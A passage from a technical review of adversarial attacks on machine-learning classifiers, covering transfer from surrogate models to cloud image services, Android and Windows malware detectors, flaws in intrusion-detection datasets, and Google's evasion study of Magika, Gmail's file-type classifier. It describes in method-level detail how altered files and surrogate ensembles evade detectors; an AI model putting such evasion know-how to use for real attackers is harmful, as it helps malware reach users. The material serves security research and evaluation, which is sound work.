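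The researchers first had to decide what counted as success. A laboratory classifier returns one label from a list it shares with the surrogate, while the cloud services return several labels with confidence scores, from much longer lists of their own. For a picture of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. A rule based only on the top label would wrongly count this as an error.

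Mao and colleagues therefore wrote a list of acceptable labels by hand for each object and service. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon. For Alibaba and Baidu they set the threshold at 10%, because those services give many of their labels low scores. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label for the true object remained, and as matched if the surrogate's wrong label appeared. An image can be matched without being misclassified, since the right and wrong labels may both appear. The misclassification rate also includes any images that a service would have got wrong without an attack.

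The average rates for attacks prepared on ResNet surrogates, a common family of image networks, were as follows.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The same images were more than three times as effective against Google's service as against Aliyun's. Baidu's looks vulnerable by one measure and the most resistant by the other. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the services on these figures. In the object task, differences between services explained about 65% of the variation in misclassification rates. The choice of attack algorithm explained about another 24%, and the surrogate's depth explained almost none.

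Goodman, Hao and colleagues at Baidu had earlier reported a much higher success rate, above 90%, against image services including Amazon's and Google's in *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020). They developed one attack for this purpose, trained its surrogate to imitate the service, and counted a change in the model's output as success. Mao and colleagues averaged over many settings, including weak ones, and counted an attack as successful only if every acceptable label disappeared. Both results may be correct, but neither is a general success rate for attacks on image services.

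### Six laboratory conclusions

Mao and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from earlier laboratory studies. In the table, an untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong label, and a targeted attack a particular one.

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the cloud services | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones, and heavily optimised attacks transfer worst | Much the same order | Held |
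| Untargeted attacks transfer easily and targeted ones almost never | Both succeed at rates clearly above zero | Held in part |
| Allowing a larger change to any one pixel improves transfer | The total size of the change matters much more | Held in part |
| Simpler surrogates are better | A medium depth can beat both shallower and deeper networks | Failed |
| Attacks from VGG networks transfer everywhere, and others only within their own family | No family is best throughout | Failed |
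| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two raw scores improves transfer | The gap in probabilities matters, and the gap in raw scores often does not | Failed |

The result on targeted attacks is partly due to the new measure. Mao and colleagues count a match even when the service returns the wrong label alongside the right one. In the earlier studies, the wrong label had to replace the right one, which is harder.

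Across the attacks, the total size of the change to an image's pixels had a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate, while the largest change to any one pixel had a correlation of at most 0.41. Mao and colleagues then changed every pixel by 0.1 up or down at random, without using gradients, until the surrogate made a mistake or they had tried 1,000 times. These images produced misclassification rates of 39.1% at Google, 36.7% at Baidu, 25.4% at Aliyun and 16.5% at AWS, each well above that service's average for the designed attacks.

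This casts some doubt on the one conclusion that held. Mao and colleagues suggest that one-step attacks transfer better because they rely less on details peculiar to the surrogate. But one-step attacks tend to make larger total changes, since they move every pixel by the full amount allowed, and this alone could account for much of their advantage. It might also explain why a one-step attack transferred better with the random forest of Alevcan and colleagues. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same total change and include random changes of that size as a control.

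The disagreement about simple surrogates is partly about definitions. Demontis and colleagues measured complexity by how strongly a model was regularised and how much its loss varied, whereas Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters. On the object task, attacks built on ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers worked equally well against the cloud services, while the 16-layer VGG network beat the 11-, 13- and 19-layer versions by about eight percentage points. A surrogate also has to learn the task well enough to be useful for building attacks. A two-layer network, the most complex surrogate in the earlier study, would have labelled only about 15% of the objects correctly. Mao and colleagues call their finding a complement to the earlier one, which is a better description than "failed".

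The conclusion about VGG came from Su and colleagues' 2018 comparison of 18 image models, in which the surrogate and target could belong to the same family. A cloud service may use an architecture unlike any public one, in which case no surrogate has the advantage of belonging to the target's family. Mao and colleagues tried only three surrogate families, so an untested one may work better.

The gap in raw scores failed to predict transfer because it depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by ten leaves its labels unchanged but makes the gap ten times larger. Converting the scores to probabilities removes much of this effect, and the gap in probabilities did predict transfer (p = 0.002, against p = 0.303 for raw scores). In the earlier experiments, the two gaps probably rose together.

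Mao and colleagues also found that similarity between models is hard to define. Pretraining made surrogates about five percentage points more accurate, which should have brought them closer to a well-trained commercial model. In the object task, it raised the matching rate by about two points but lowered the misclassification rate by about the same amount. Whether a surrogate resembles a product may likewise depend on which attack the researcher is testing.

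### What attacker and target have in common

Mao and colleagues could not see how their surrogates differed from the services. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) controlled both the surrogate and target models. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance of the ground truth, meaning the proportions of the classes in the training data. The two models can match or differ on each of the three, which makes eight cases, from a perfect match to no match.

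Alecci and colleagues set three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google. They trained three architectures on each set at four levels of balance, from 50:50 to 20:80, for a total of 72 models. Within each task, they used every model as both surrogate and target, with seven established attacks and six simple edits such as blurring. They ran 12,960 tests in total.

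Attacks transferred worst between models with different architectures, where many almost never succeeded. The one attack designed to transfer did best in most cases. Simple edits beat the seven established attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the architectures differed. This is more evidence for including a crude control, such as simple edits, in evaluations.

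When the target was trained on four majority images for every minority image, attackers could easily make a minority image pass as the majority class, whatever the balance of their own data. Making a majority image pass as the minority class was very hard. Malware is the minority class in most real traffic, so Alecci and colleagues suggest that malware detectors may be especially exposed. That is plausible, but a vendor can offset an unbalanced training set by moving the detection threshold, and the experiment did not vary the threshold.

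The evidence on the effect of data sources is weaker. The statistical test compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. In both groups, the surrogate and target were trained on different sources, so the test can show that one direction is easier, but not how much a mismatch reduces attack success.

Alecci and colleagues describe their tasks as somewhat toy-like and propose malware, spam and network intrusion as next steps. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) has since applied the approach to deepfake detectors.

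### From images to security detectors

Some of this applies directly to security detectors. They also have gradients or thresholds, and the target's own fragility and the definition of success affect their results in the same way. The problem of multiple labels mostly disappears, because a detector classifies inputs as either malicious or benign. However, only one kind of error helps the attacker, and the two kinds can occur at different rates. In the face task, Baidu's service classified 11.7% of altered male faces as female but only 6.9% of altered female faces as male.

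The largest difference is in what the attacker knows about the input. Demontis and colleagues assume that even a black-box attacker knows the features, which is reasonable for images because everyone starts from pixels. But a vendor of malware detectors can choose its own features and keep them secret. An attacker who doesn't know them may change features that the product ignores, or accidentally change ones that it uses.

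*REPLICANT* measures how well attacks transfer between Android malware detectors. The researchers trained seven types of detector on three feature sets and two years of apps, then tried all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. The surrogate and target were always trained on different apps. The attack adds pieces of benign apps to the malware. In one version, the attacker prepares an app on the surrogate and submits it to the target unchanged. In the other, the attacker uses a strategy learned on the surrogate and may submit up to 20 versions to the target, seeing only its verdicts.

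| What else differs | Ready-made app | Up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Year of the training data | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of model | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| All three | 41.3% | 73.0% |

As in the DUMB experiments, a different type of model reduced transfer. A different feature set, which those experiments did not include, reduced it slightly more. The year made no difference, but all the apps came from Google Play, so the result does not cover a vendor with other sources of data.

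A surrogate is an imperfect copy of the target even when it is the same type of model and uses the same features. In that case, ready-made apps evaded the target only 59.4% of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports a similar result for Gmail's file-type classifier. Attacks prepared on a copy trained with another random seed worked 35% of the time, compared with 90% for direct attacks.

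Results also vary widely around the averages. When all three conditions differed, 4.2% of ready-made apps evaded DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, but 41.1% evaded it with repeated tries. A test that submits each file once could make this detector look almost immune. Whether a product lets attackers see its verdicts can matter more than which surrogate they use.

*REPLICANT* includes the kind of control that the image studies call for, an attacker who chose at random which additions to make and when to submit. This attacker evaded detection 59.4% of the time across all pairings. Under the same conditions, three published attacks scored between 56.6% and 65.2%, and the new attack scored 78.8%. Much of the published attacks' success therefore came from the available changes and the repeated tries, and little came from information from the surrogate.

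The labelling rule also affected the success rate. The main experiment counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. When the researchers raised the threshold to four, the new attack's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute the rise to better surrogates and a larger test set, because all the detectors now recognised more of the malware. Since changing the labelling rule moved the rate by 15 points, it is hard to treat either figure as a forecast of the attack's success against a real product.

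The ranking of attacks on one type of system does not reliably carry over to another either. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports transfer from a neural network to several network intrusion detectors. The one-step attack, its iterative counterpart and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes misclassification, all had median success rates between 82% and 88%. On the cloud image services, DeepFool had been among the worst at causing misclassification, and the one-step attack had clearly beaten the iterative one. A heavily optimised attack did poorly on both types of system, averaging 47% on the intrusion detectors.

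Different detectors may share a weakness because they rely on the same few features. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) compares linear models with two kinds of tree-based model. The median cost of evasion was the same for all of them, and successful evasions concentrated on a small set of features that were easy to change and strongly influenced the verdict. The experiment did not test whether attacks transfer between models, but its results suggest when to expect this. An attack built on a stand-in may well work on a phishing product that uses those features, even if the two models are of different types, but it may fail if the product also checks something that the phisher cannot easily change.

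Defenders also use transferred attacks to test robustness, but this can make a detector look more robust than it is. *Phantomware* (2026) reports that a Windows malware detector trained on additional synthetic data caught 1,886 of 1,961 transferred samples, or 96%. This is good evidence that the detector can stop attackers who reuse old samples, but weaker evidence that it can stop those who adapt to it, given how effective repeated attempts were in *REPLICANT*.

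*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors and tested every altered program on all of them, including those it was not made to attack. Some of the detectors were certifiable, meaning that their design guarantees a stable verdict under certain small changes. Attacking these directly would have taken too much computing, so they were tested only with transferred attacks, which Ponte and colleagues acknowledge might favour them. The certifiable versions of BBDnn, a neural network that reads raw bytes, still scored only 0.45 to 0.62 for robustness, against 0.79 for the ordinary version, so the easier test cannot explain the difference. The certifiable versions of another network, AvastStyleConv, scored 0.04 to 0.19, against 0.01 for the ordinary version. The easier test could account for some or all of this apparent improvement, and only direct attacks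 on the certifiable versions would show how much.

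## The same detectors on laboratory data and on users' machines

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the detector's accuracy before the attack. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 malicious programs in the laboratory, and an attack hides 40% of those 95. The number missed rises from 5 to 43. If the same detector catches only 20 of 100 on users' machines, and the attack works equally well there, the number missed rises from 80 to 88. The attack does much less harm in the second case because the detector was already missing most of the malware. Several research groups have measured this starting accuracy by moving detectors from laboratory data to more realistic data, without designing any attack.

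### Sandboxes and users' machines

The most direct comparison is *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which studied behavioural detectors for Windows. These detectors judge a program by its trace, a record of actions such as creating files and starting processes. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, but a product on a user's machine has to judge the trace the program leaves there, because running every program in a sandbox first would take too long.

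Kaya and colleagues got their field data from a commercial antivirus vendor, whose software recorded about one million traces of 26,000 programs on customers' machines in over 100 countries. About 900 of the programs were malicious. They also collected sandbox traces of about 150,000 programs from the same period, using one Chinese and one American sandbox. They kept only the kinds of action that all three sources recorded, then trained detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

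They tried three types of model from earlier research. The simplest, which counts short sequences of words in the trace, did best on users' machines. The table shows the share of malware this model caught at a false-positive rate of 1%, according to Kaya and colleagues' public leaderboard.

| Trained on | Tested in sandbox 1 | Tested in sandbox 2 | Tested on users' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 | 93.2% | 63.5% | 16.7% |
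| Sandbox 1, improved training | 69.0% | 57.6% | 21.6% |
| Users' machines | 9.0% | 20.9% | 49.5% |
| Users' machines, improved training | 10.0% | 19.6% | 51.8% |

The model trained in sandbox 1 lost almost a third of its detections in another sandbox and over 80% on users' machines. The model trained on users' machines caught only 9% of the malware in sandbox 1.

Even 16.7% is optimistic, because Kaya and colleagues trained each type of model with many different settings and reported the average of the 20 versions that did best on the test programs from users' machines. When they chose the versions by their sandbox results, as a researcher without field data would have to, the same type of model caught between 7.5% and 14.2%. The versions that did best in sandbox 1 caught 95.0% there and 11.2% on users' machines.

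The field test had about 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs. A model that detects 16.7% of the malicious programs and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones therefore raises more false alarms (about 81) than correct ones (about 67).

For two of the three types of model trained in sandbox 1, the versions that did best in that sandbox were no more likely than others to do well on users' machines (correlations of 0.03 and −0.17). For the third type, the rankings in the sandbox and on users' machines largely agreed (0.84). The improved training in the table raised detection on users' machines by five percentage points but lowered it in sandbox 1 by 24, so a researcher who tested only in that sandbox would have rejected it.

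### The effect of the earlier stages

Part of the fall comes from the detector's position in the pipeline. A typical product first applies lists of known files, signatures (byte patterns from known malware) and static detectors, which settle the easy cases. The behavioural detector runs only on the remaining programs, whereas a laboratory test usually runs it on all of them. On users' machines, 23.8% of the malicious test programs belonged to no known family, compared with 4.8% in the sandbox data.

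To measure this effect, Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox test set so that each malware family was as common as it was on users' machines. Detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, although the detector and the sandbox had not changed.

The full effect may be larger, because the matching covered only the malware. The benign programs that reach the last stage are also unusually hard to distinguish from malware. Nearly 8% of those in the field test were updates to Microsoft's antivirus program, which resemble malware because they change sensitive parts of the system. When these updates were the only benign programs in the test, the chance that the model scored a random malicious program above a random benign one fell from 87.5% to 62.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

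Researchers often make the test easier still by discarding programs on which antivirus engines disagree, even though behavioural detectors exist largely to handle such programs. Kaya and colleagues counted a program as borderline if between 1 and 19 engines flagged it, as they did for 27.7% of the field test set. Removing these programs raised the detection rate of the model trained on data from users' machines from 49.5% to 66.9%.

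Even simple early stages change which programs reach later ones. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage research pipeline whose first stage uses 236 public signatures and a list of known Windows files. That stage classified about a fifth of the 100,212 training programs. A vendor with its own signatures would probably classify more at this stage.

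Static detectors have the same problem, since signature checks usually run before them. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses it by providing a dataset of 3.2 million files with a separate "challenge" set. This set contains 6,315 malicious files that at first evaded all of the roughly 70 antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal. When each file was scanned again a month or more later, at least five unrelated engines detected it. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the detector released with the dataset catches 94.48% of ordinary test malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, but substantially less of the challenge set. The challenge set is better suited to testing difficult cases than to estimating a product's detection rate, because evading some 70 engines is harder than evading the early stages of one product,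 and VirusTotal's engines can differ from the products people install.

A product can perform well overall even if its last stage has a low detection rate. If the early stages stop 95% of malware and the behavioural detector catches 49% of the rest, the product stops about 97.5%. With a behavioural detector that catches 17%, it stops about 95.9%. The totals are close, but the better detector prevents almost two-fifths of the infections that the other would allow.

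### Different behaviour on different machines

The harder malware explains the fall from 93% to about 63%, but not the further fall to 17%. Kaya and colleagues attribute much of this second fall to programs behaving differently on different machines.

The distance between two traces is near 0 when they are almost identical. For programs from the browser company Opera, this distance averaged 0.05 between traces from sandbox 1 and 0.69 between traces from users' machines. Part of the difference arises because sandboxes are poor at imitating people. For example, the launcher for the game platform Roblox downloads files or starts a game depending on what the user clicks. It wrote only a log file in sandbox 1, and neither sandbox recorded it starting a game.

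Sandboxes also add their own clues. The Chinese sandbox apparently came with Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser, installed, and some malware attaches itself to other programs it finds. Sogou appeared in the traces of 9% of the training programs from that sandbox, and all of those were malicious. On users' machines it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such clues.

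Very short traces were another misleading signal. Some malware stops early when it recognises a sandbox, so the shortest sandbox traces tend to come from malware, and the detectors learned to treat them as suspicious. On users' machines, the shortest traces were no more likely than others to be malicious. About a fifth of the traces there had fewer than ten actions. The sandbox-trained model caught 15% of the malware among these, compared with 20% across all traces.

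Kaya and colleagues also compared 9 malware families that probably evade sandboxes with 21 that probably do not. The model caught a larger share of programs from the evasive families in the sandbox (89.8% against 83.0%) and a smaller share on users' machines (20.4% against 23.3%). The sandbox result supports their explanation, but the result on users' machines adds little, because that test included only 49 evasive programs and the difference amounts to one or two of them.

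### Noisy labels and better training

Training on data from users' machines avoids the sandbox clues, but the model trained this way still missed half the malware. It had to learn from unreliable labels as well as from difficult programs with varied behaviour. Kaya and colleagues labelled a program malicious if more than five engines on VirusTotal flagged it. Under this rule, 6 of the 19 Roblox programs in the training set counted as malicious, but none of the 29 in the test set did. The model then gave harmless Roblox programs fairly high malware scores.

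They consider the overall effect of such errors minimal, because 97% of the labels they used for the field training set agree with more recent ones. They may be underestimating the effect. Only about 500 of the roughly 17,000 programs in the training set were malicious, and a 3% disagreement is also around 500 programs. If the errors were concentrated among the malicious programs, they could do considerable harm.

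The improved training in the table addresses these causes. For the model trained on users' machines, Kaya and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels of borderline programs with values between 0 and 1, which raised detection from 49.5% to 50.6%. For the sandbox-trained model, they resampled the training data to match the malware families found on users' machines, which raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. They then penalised both models for treating the same program's traces differently across environments, which brought detection to 51.8% and 21.6%. The total gain for the model trained on users' machines amounts to about nine malicious programs in the test set. They also chose the best versions on those same programs, so the gain could be due to chance.

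### How far the field results reach

The data came from one vendor's customers over about six months in 2018. They include only programs that the vendor's earlier stages had failed to classify, so the vendor had at first missed all the malware in the data. Kaya and colleagues could find fewer than 10% of the original files, so they could not run a whole pipeline. They also could not make new sandbox traces under controlled settings, because old malware often behaves differently once its servers are gone. A sandbox set up to resemble users' machines more closely might therefore produce better training data than the two they used.

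The training set was also much smaller than a vendor's would be. In a separate experiment, detection on users' machines rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as Kaya and colleagues used a quarter, half and all of their field data. They doubt that more data would close the gap with sandbox results. Still, if each further doubling added five points, a vendor with eight times as much data would gain 15 points. The study is strong evidence that a detector can score 95% in a sandbox and still perform very poorly on users' machines, but the figures of 17% and 49% are not estimates of what current products catch.

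Researchers still test newer methods on sandbox data. *Trident* (2026) tested Google's language model Gemini 3 on sandbox reports about Windows programs. By the paper's counts, the model flagged about 96% of the malware and 9% of the benign programs. Gemini 3 may depend less on one sandbox's quirks than a model trained on that sandbox's data, but the test cannot establish this because it used only sandbox reports.

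### Training on the past and testing on the future

Laboratory data can also mislead when researchers ignore dates. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common procedure, they divide the data at random into ten parts and test a detector on each part after training it on the other nine. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a random division usually puts some members of each family in the training data. A deployed detector must detect families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

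Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference on Android apps. They set three conditions for a realistic test:

- all training apps must be older than all test apps
- the benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates
- the share of malware in the test must match its share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They report F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate (TPR):

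F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The third condition matters because precision depends on how common malware is. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% has an F1 of about 0.87 if 10% of the test apps are malicious and 0.95 if 90% are.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on more apps in an extended version of *TESSERACT*. The table shows their results with 10% malware in both training and testing. In the time-ordered tests, they trained each detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from all later years without retraining.

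| Data | Detector | F1, random split | F1, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129,728 apps, 2014–2016 | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 129,728 apps, 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 259,230 apps, 2014–2018 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 259,230 apps, 2014–2018 | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, had the best published score of the detectors in the first study, up to 0.99, on data with 86% malware. It came last under realistic conditions. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, came first in the 2018 study, with an average monthly F1 of 0.64 against Drebin's 0.58, but fell behind Drebin in the longer test. Even when a test handles dates carefully, its ranking may depend on the years it covers.

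Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) confirmed this problem in *Beyond the TESSERACT* by comparing two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, which both meet the three conditions and overlap in 2014–2018. They trained each detector on one year and tested it on the next. Drebin's score averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. On Transcendent, the MalScan detector scored between 0.42 and 0.83, depending on the years. It beat Drebin in one of the four pairs of years and lost in the other three.

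The choice of app store had an even larger effect. When Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from Google Play, it scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps and 0.27 on apps from other stores. They took both the benign and the malicious apps from the same stores, so the drop was not due only to the shortcut that Arp and colleagues found, in which a classifier learned to tell stores apart. On newer Google Play data from 2021–2023, with 10% malware, none of the five detectors they tested scored above 0.46. Of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed, 40 broke at least three of their recommendations on dates, sources, labels and size.

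Windows detectors seem to age more slowly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector trained on three months of Windows files and tested on each later month. Its ability to separate malicious from benign files stayed almost perfect, but a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced 0.62% in the worst month. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70–96% of malware from these families, compared with 97–99% from known families. In the last two months it caught 96.2% of all malware, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5%.

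Vendors update their detectors, so the falls in the Android tests overstate the decline of a product that is retrained regularly. Age is unlikely to explain the fall from sandboxes to users' machines, since Kaya and colleagues used sandbox and field traces from the same period. They tested this explanation with a method for spotting unfamiliar inputs, set to reject 10% of the test traces from the sandbox used for training. It rejected 53% of the malicious traces from users' machines and 39% of the benign ones, whereas in earlier studies of change over time, mostly the malware became unfamiliar.

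### Errors in intrusion-detection datasets

In network intrusion research, some of the most widely used data contain errors. The best-known case is CIC-IDS2017, for which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity simulated 25 users and a series of attacks over five days. The program CICFlowMeter then turned the traffic into flows, which are records of single connections with about 80 measurements each. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that the program ended some connections at the wrong point, duplicated or miscalculated some measurements, and misidentified protocols. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, also lists duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels, and reports that users found such errors in the institute's 2018 dataset too.

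These faults can raise or lower a score. A wrong label can make a correct answer count as an error. Duplicates tend to raise the score, because a random split can put copies of the same flow in both training and test data. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attack flows in a test are copies of training flows, and the detector catches all 600 but only half of the other 400. Its reported detection rate is 80%, although it catches only 50% of new attacks.

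*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 and cites earlier evidence that errors in the original substantially change reported performance. It also removes exact duplicates and identical flows with conflicting labels, leaving 1,432,904 benign flows and 281,406 attack flows from the four attack categories it uses. Nearly 95% of the attack flows are attempts to overload a server. Only 7,695 are port scans, which look for open services on a network, and 6,933 are attempts to guess passwords.

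A detector that caught every overload attack and nothing else would therefore catch 95% of the attacks in the cleaned data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses a more even test sample, with 10,000 overload flows and 4,389 other attack flows, on which the same detector would catch 69% of the attacks. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that studies of CIC-IDS2017 use different versions of its attack categories, and some leave categories out, which makes their detectors hard to compare.

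An evasion attack can also exploit these errors, and may then stop working once someone corrects them. Correcting the dataset removes that risk, but its traffic still comes from simulated users in 2017, so a detector's score on it can differ from its accuracy on a company's network.

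## Gmail's file-type classifier, studied with Google's cooperation

Milad Nasr and nine colleagues all worked at Google or Google DeepMind when they wrote *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025, so they didn't have to guess how the company's product differed from a stand-in, as outside researchers usually do. They attacked a neural network that helped Gmail scan attachments and measured how well the attack worked for someone with only an imperfect copy of the network. They also sent a malicious file through Gmail itself, and Google then changed the network.

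### A classifier that picks the scanner

The network, called Magika, identifies a file's type from its contents, since a sender can give a file any name. It does not look for malware. According to *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), Gmail needs to know the type because it refuses some types of attachment, such as programs, and scans others with specialised malware scanners. These scanners need too much computing power to run on every file.

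Gmail checks an attachment in three stages. First, a fast scanner looks for signatures of known malware. Magika and some older file-type tools then choose a specialised scanner, which examines the file.

Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and gives a probability for each of 113 file types. Its average F1 was 99% on a test set of 1.2 million files. According to Google's *Magika* (2024), the post announcing its public release, the classifier handles hundreds of billions of files a week from Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing. Google says its accuracy lets the specialised document scanners examine 11% more files.

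If Magika identifies a file wrongly, malware can get through although nobody has attacked the scanner. Let *r* be the share of malicious PDFs that reach the PDF scanner, *d* the share of those that it detects, and *w* the share that the wrong scanner would detect. The pipeline then catches

*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *w*

of them. Suppose the PDF scanner detects 95% of malicious PDFs and a scanner for Windows programs detects 5%. If 99% of the PDFs reach the right scanner, the pipeline catches 94.1%. If an attack on Magika cuts that share to 10%, the pipeline catches 14%, although the PDF scanner is as good as before. These numbers are invented. Nasr and colleagues report no detection rates for Gmail's scanners, so their success rates against Magika do not translate into rates of malware delivered.

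Google published Magika's weights, the parameters a network learns in training, in February 2024. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail was running the same version. They sent several files through the service, saw the same behaviour, and confirmed that the weights were identical. White-box access was realistic here because anyone could download the model.

Magika's developers, Fratantonio and colleagues, had already warned in a paper that attackers could use the open model to find small changes to a file that would mislead it, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Gmail adopted it anyway because it was more accurate than the older tools on many important file types. Seven of the ten people who later attacked Magika had co-written that paper.

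### Thirteen changed bytes

Nasr and colleagues began with 1,130 files, ten of each type, and ignored whether the altered files would still open. They adapted a search method from language-model research, which uses gradients to choose small changes to a text, to choose individual bytes to overwrite. Magika misidentified over half of the binary files with fewer than three bytes changed, and nearly all of them with ten. The paper reports a 90% success rate across all file types, but gives the number of changed bytes as five in one place and ten in another.

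Most of these files were probably harmless, although the paper describes them as malicious. They came from Magika's test set, and Magika's developers had discarded every file from VirusTotal that any antivirus engine flagged. This hardly matters for a test of Magika, which identifies a file's format, not whether it is malicious, but it means the 90% measures file-type errors rather than malware that escaped detection. The average also weights every file type equally, so a format that people rarely email counts as much as PDF.

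The researchers then required the altered files to remain valid, meaning that the recipient's operating system still had to recognise the file and the program that opened it still had to find the structure it expected. They built a separate procedure for each of seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and Linux programs. Each procedure altered only parts that do not affect what the file does. The attack succeeded in 90% of cases with at most 13 changed bytes, and in all cases with no limit. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

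Keeping the files valid therefore hindered this attacker little, probably because file formats leave room for content that Magika reads but the program opening the file ignores. An attacker who can change such content freely has almost as much freedom as someone altering the pixels of an image. In the Android competition, by contrast, some detectors caught far more malware when the attacker had to produce a working app.

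It is less certain that the altered malware still worked. Nasr and colleagues designed the changes to preserve its function, but they tested only the files in their Gmail demonstration, using isolated environments. Scano and colleagues had found that rebuilt Android apps could install correctly and still not work. The untested files probably did work, because changing a few bytes that a program doesn't use is much less likely to break it than rebuilding an app, but testing them would have provided better evidence.

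The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. They use it mainly to compare defences. Malware with 1,000 changed bytes is as harmful as malware with 13, and the recipient won't notice the changes in either case. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, even when a file is several megabytes, so 13 bytes is 0.8% of what it reads. That proportion is in line with attacks on other classifiers.

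### Attacks from imperfect copies

Google could have responded by running a different model in Gmail from the one it publishes. Nasr and colleagues tested how different the private model would have to be. They collected about 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub, following the Magika developers' method, and trained surrogate models on them. They prepared attacks on the surrogates and tried them on targets that each differed from the surrogate in one respect, using the same 1,130 files in every test.

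| How the target differs from the attacker's copy | Attack prepared on one model | Attack prepared on many models |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 90% at ten bytes | Not needed |
| Random seed | 35% at ten bytes | Close to the direct attack |
| Architecture | Lower than with the same architecture | Better, but with no guarantee of success |
| Which bytes the model reads | Much lower | Above 90% |

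Changing the random seed changes the network's starting values and the order of its training examples, but not its design or the kind of data. An outside researcher is unlikely to build such a close stand-in for a vendor's secret model, yet the attack's success rate still fell by more than half. A researcher who saw only the 35% success rate might conclude that the target was fairly robust, even though a direct attack would have defeated it almost every time.

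Training several surrogates recovers much of the loss, because the attack must then fool all of them at once and cannot depend on the quirks of one. A rough model shows the effect. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part that all the networks share, with length 1, and a part peculiar to that network, with squared length 3. Suppose also that the peculiar parts are all at right angles to one another and to the shared part. Averaging the gradients of *N* surrogates leaves the shared part unchanged and reduces the squared length of the peculiar part to 3/*N*. The alignment between this average and the target's gradient, which governs how well the attack transfers, is

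cos θ = 1 / √(4 × (1 + 3/*N*))

This comes to 0.25 for one surrogate, 0.44 for ten and 0.49 for a hundred. It never exceeds 0.5, because the target has a component that the surrogates do not share. An attacker can partly compensate by changing more bytes, and Nasr and colleagues found that larger changes did help.

To test the effect of architecture, the researchers varied the number and size of the surrogates' layers and kept only designs that were at least 95% accurate. An attacker with a single released model had to change more bytes than before, but attacking a varied group of surrogates together worked better.

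In the preprocessing test, the target read different stretches of each file than the published model did, shifted by up to a few hundred bytes, and the attacker did not know which stretches it read. A single surrogate was of little use. But the number of ways to choose three stretches is limited, and an attacker who trained enough surrogates on randomly chosen stretches reached a success rate above 90%. The largest group had 4,096 surrogates. An attacker who could also query the target to narrow down the hidden settings needed less computation.

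These attacks could take a lot of computing time. Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days to train the original Magika on one graphics card. At that rate, training 4,096 surrogates would take 77 years on one card, or about four weeks on a thousand. Shorter training might well be enough, since Magika was already very accurate after a few passes through the data. A criminal group that sends ordinary phishing emails would still have easier options, and some researchers doubt that real attackers use gradients at all.

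### Adversarial training, unpairing and secret keys

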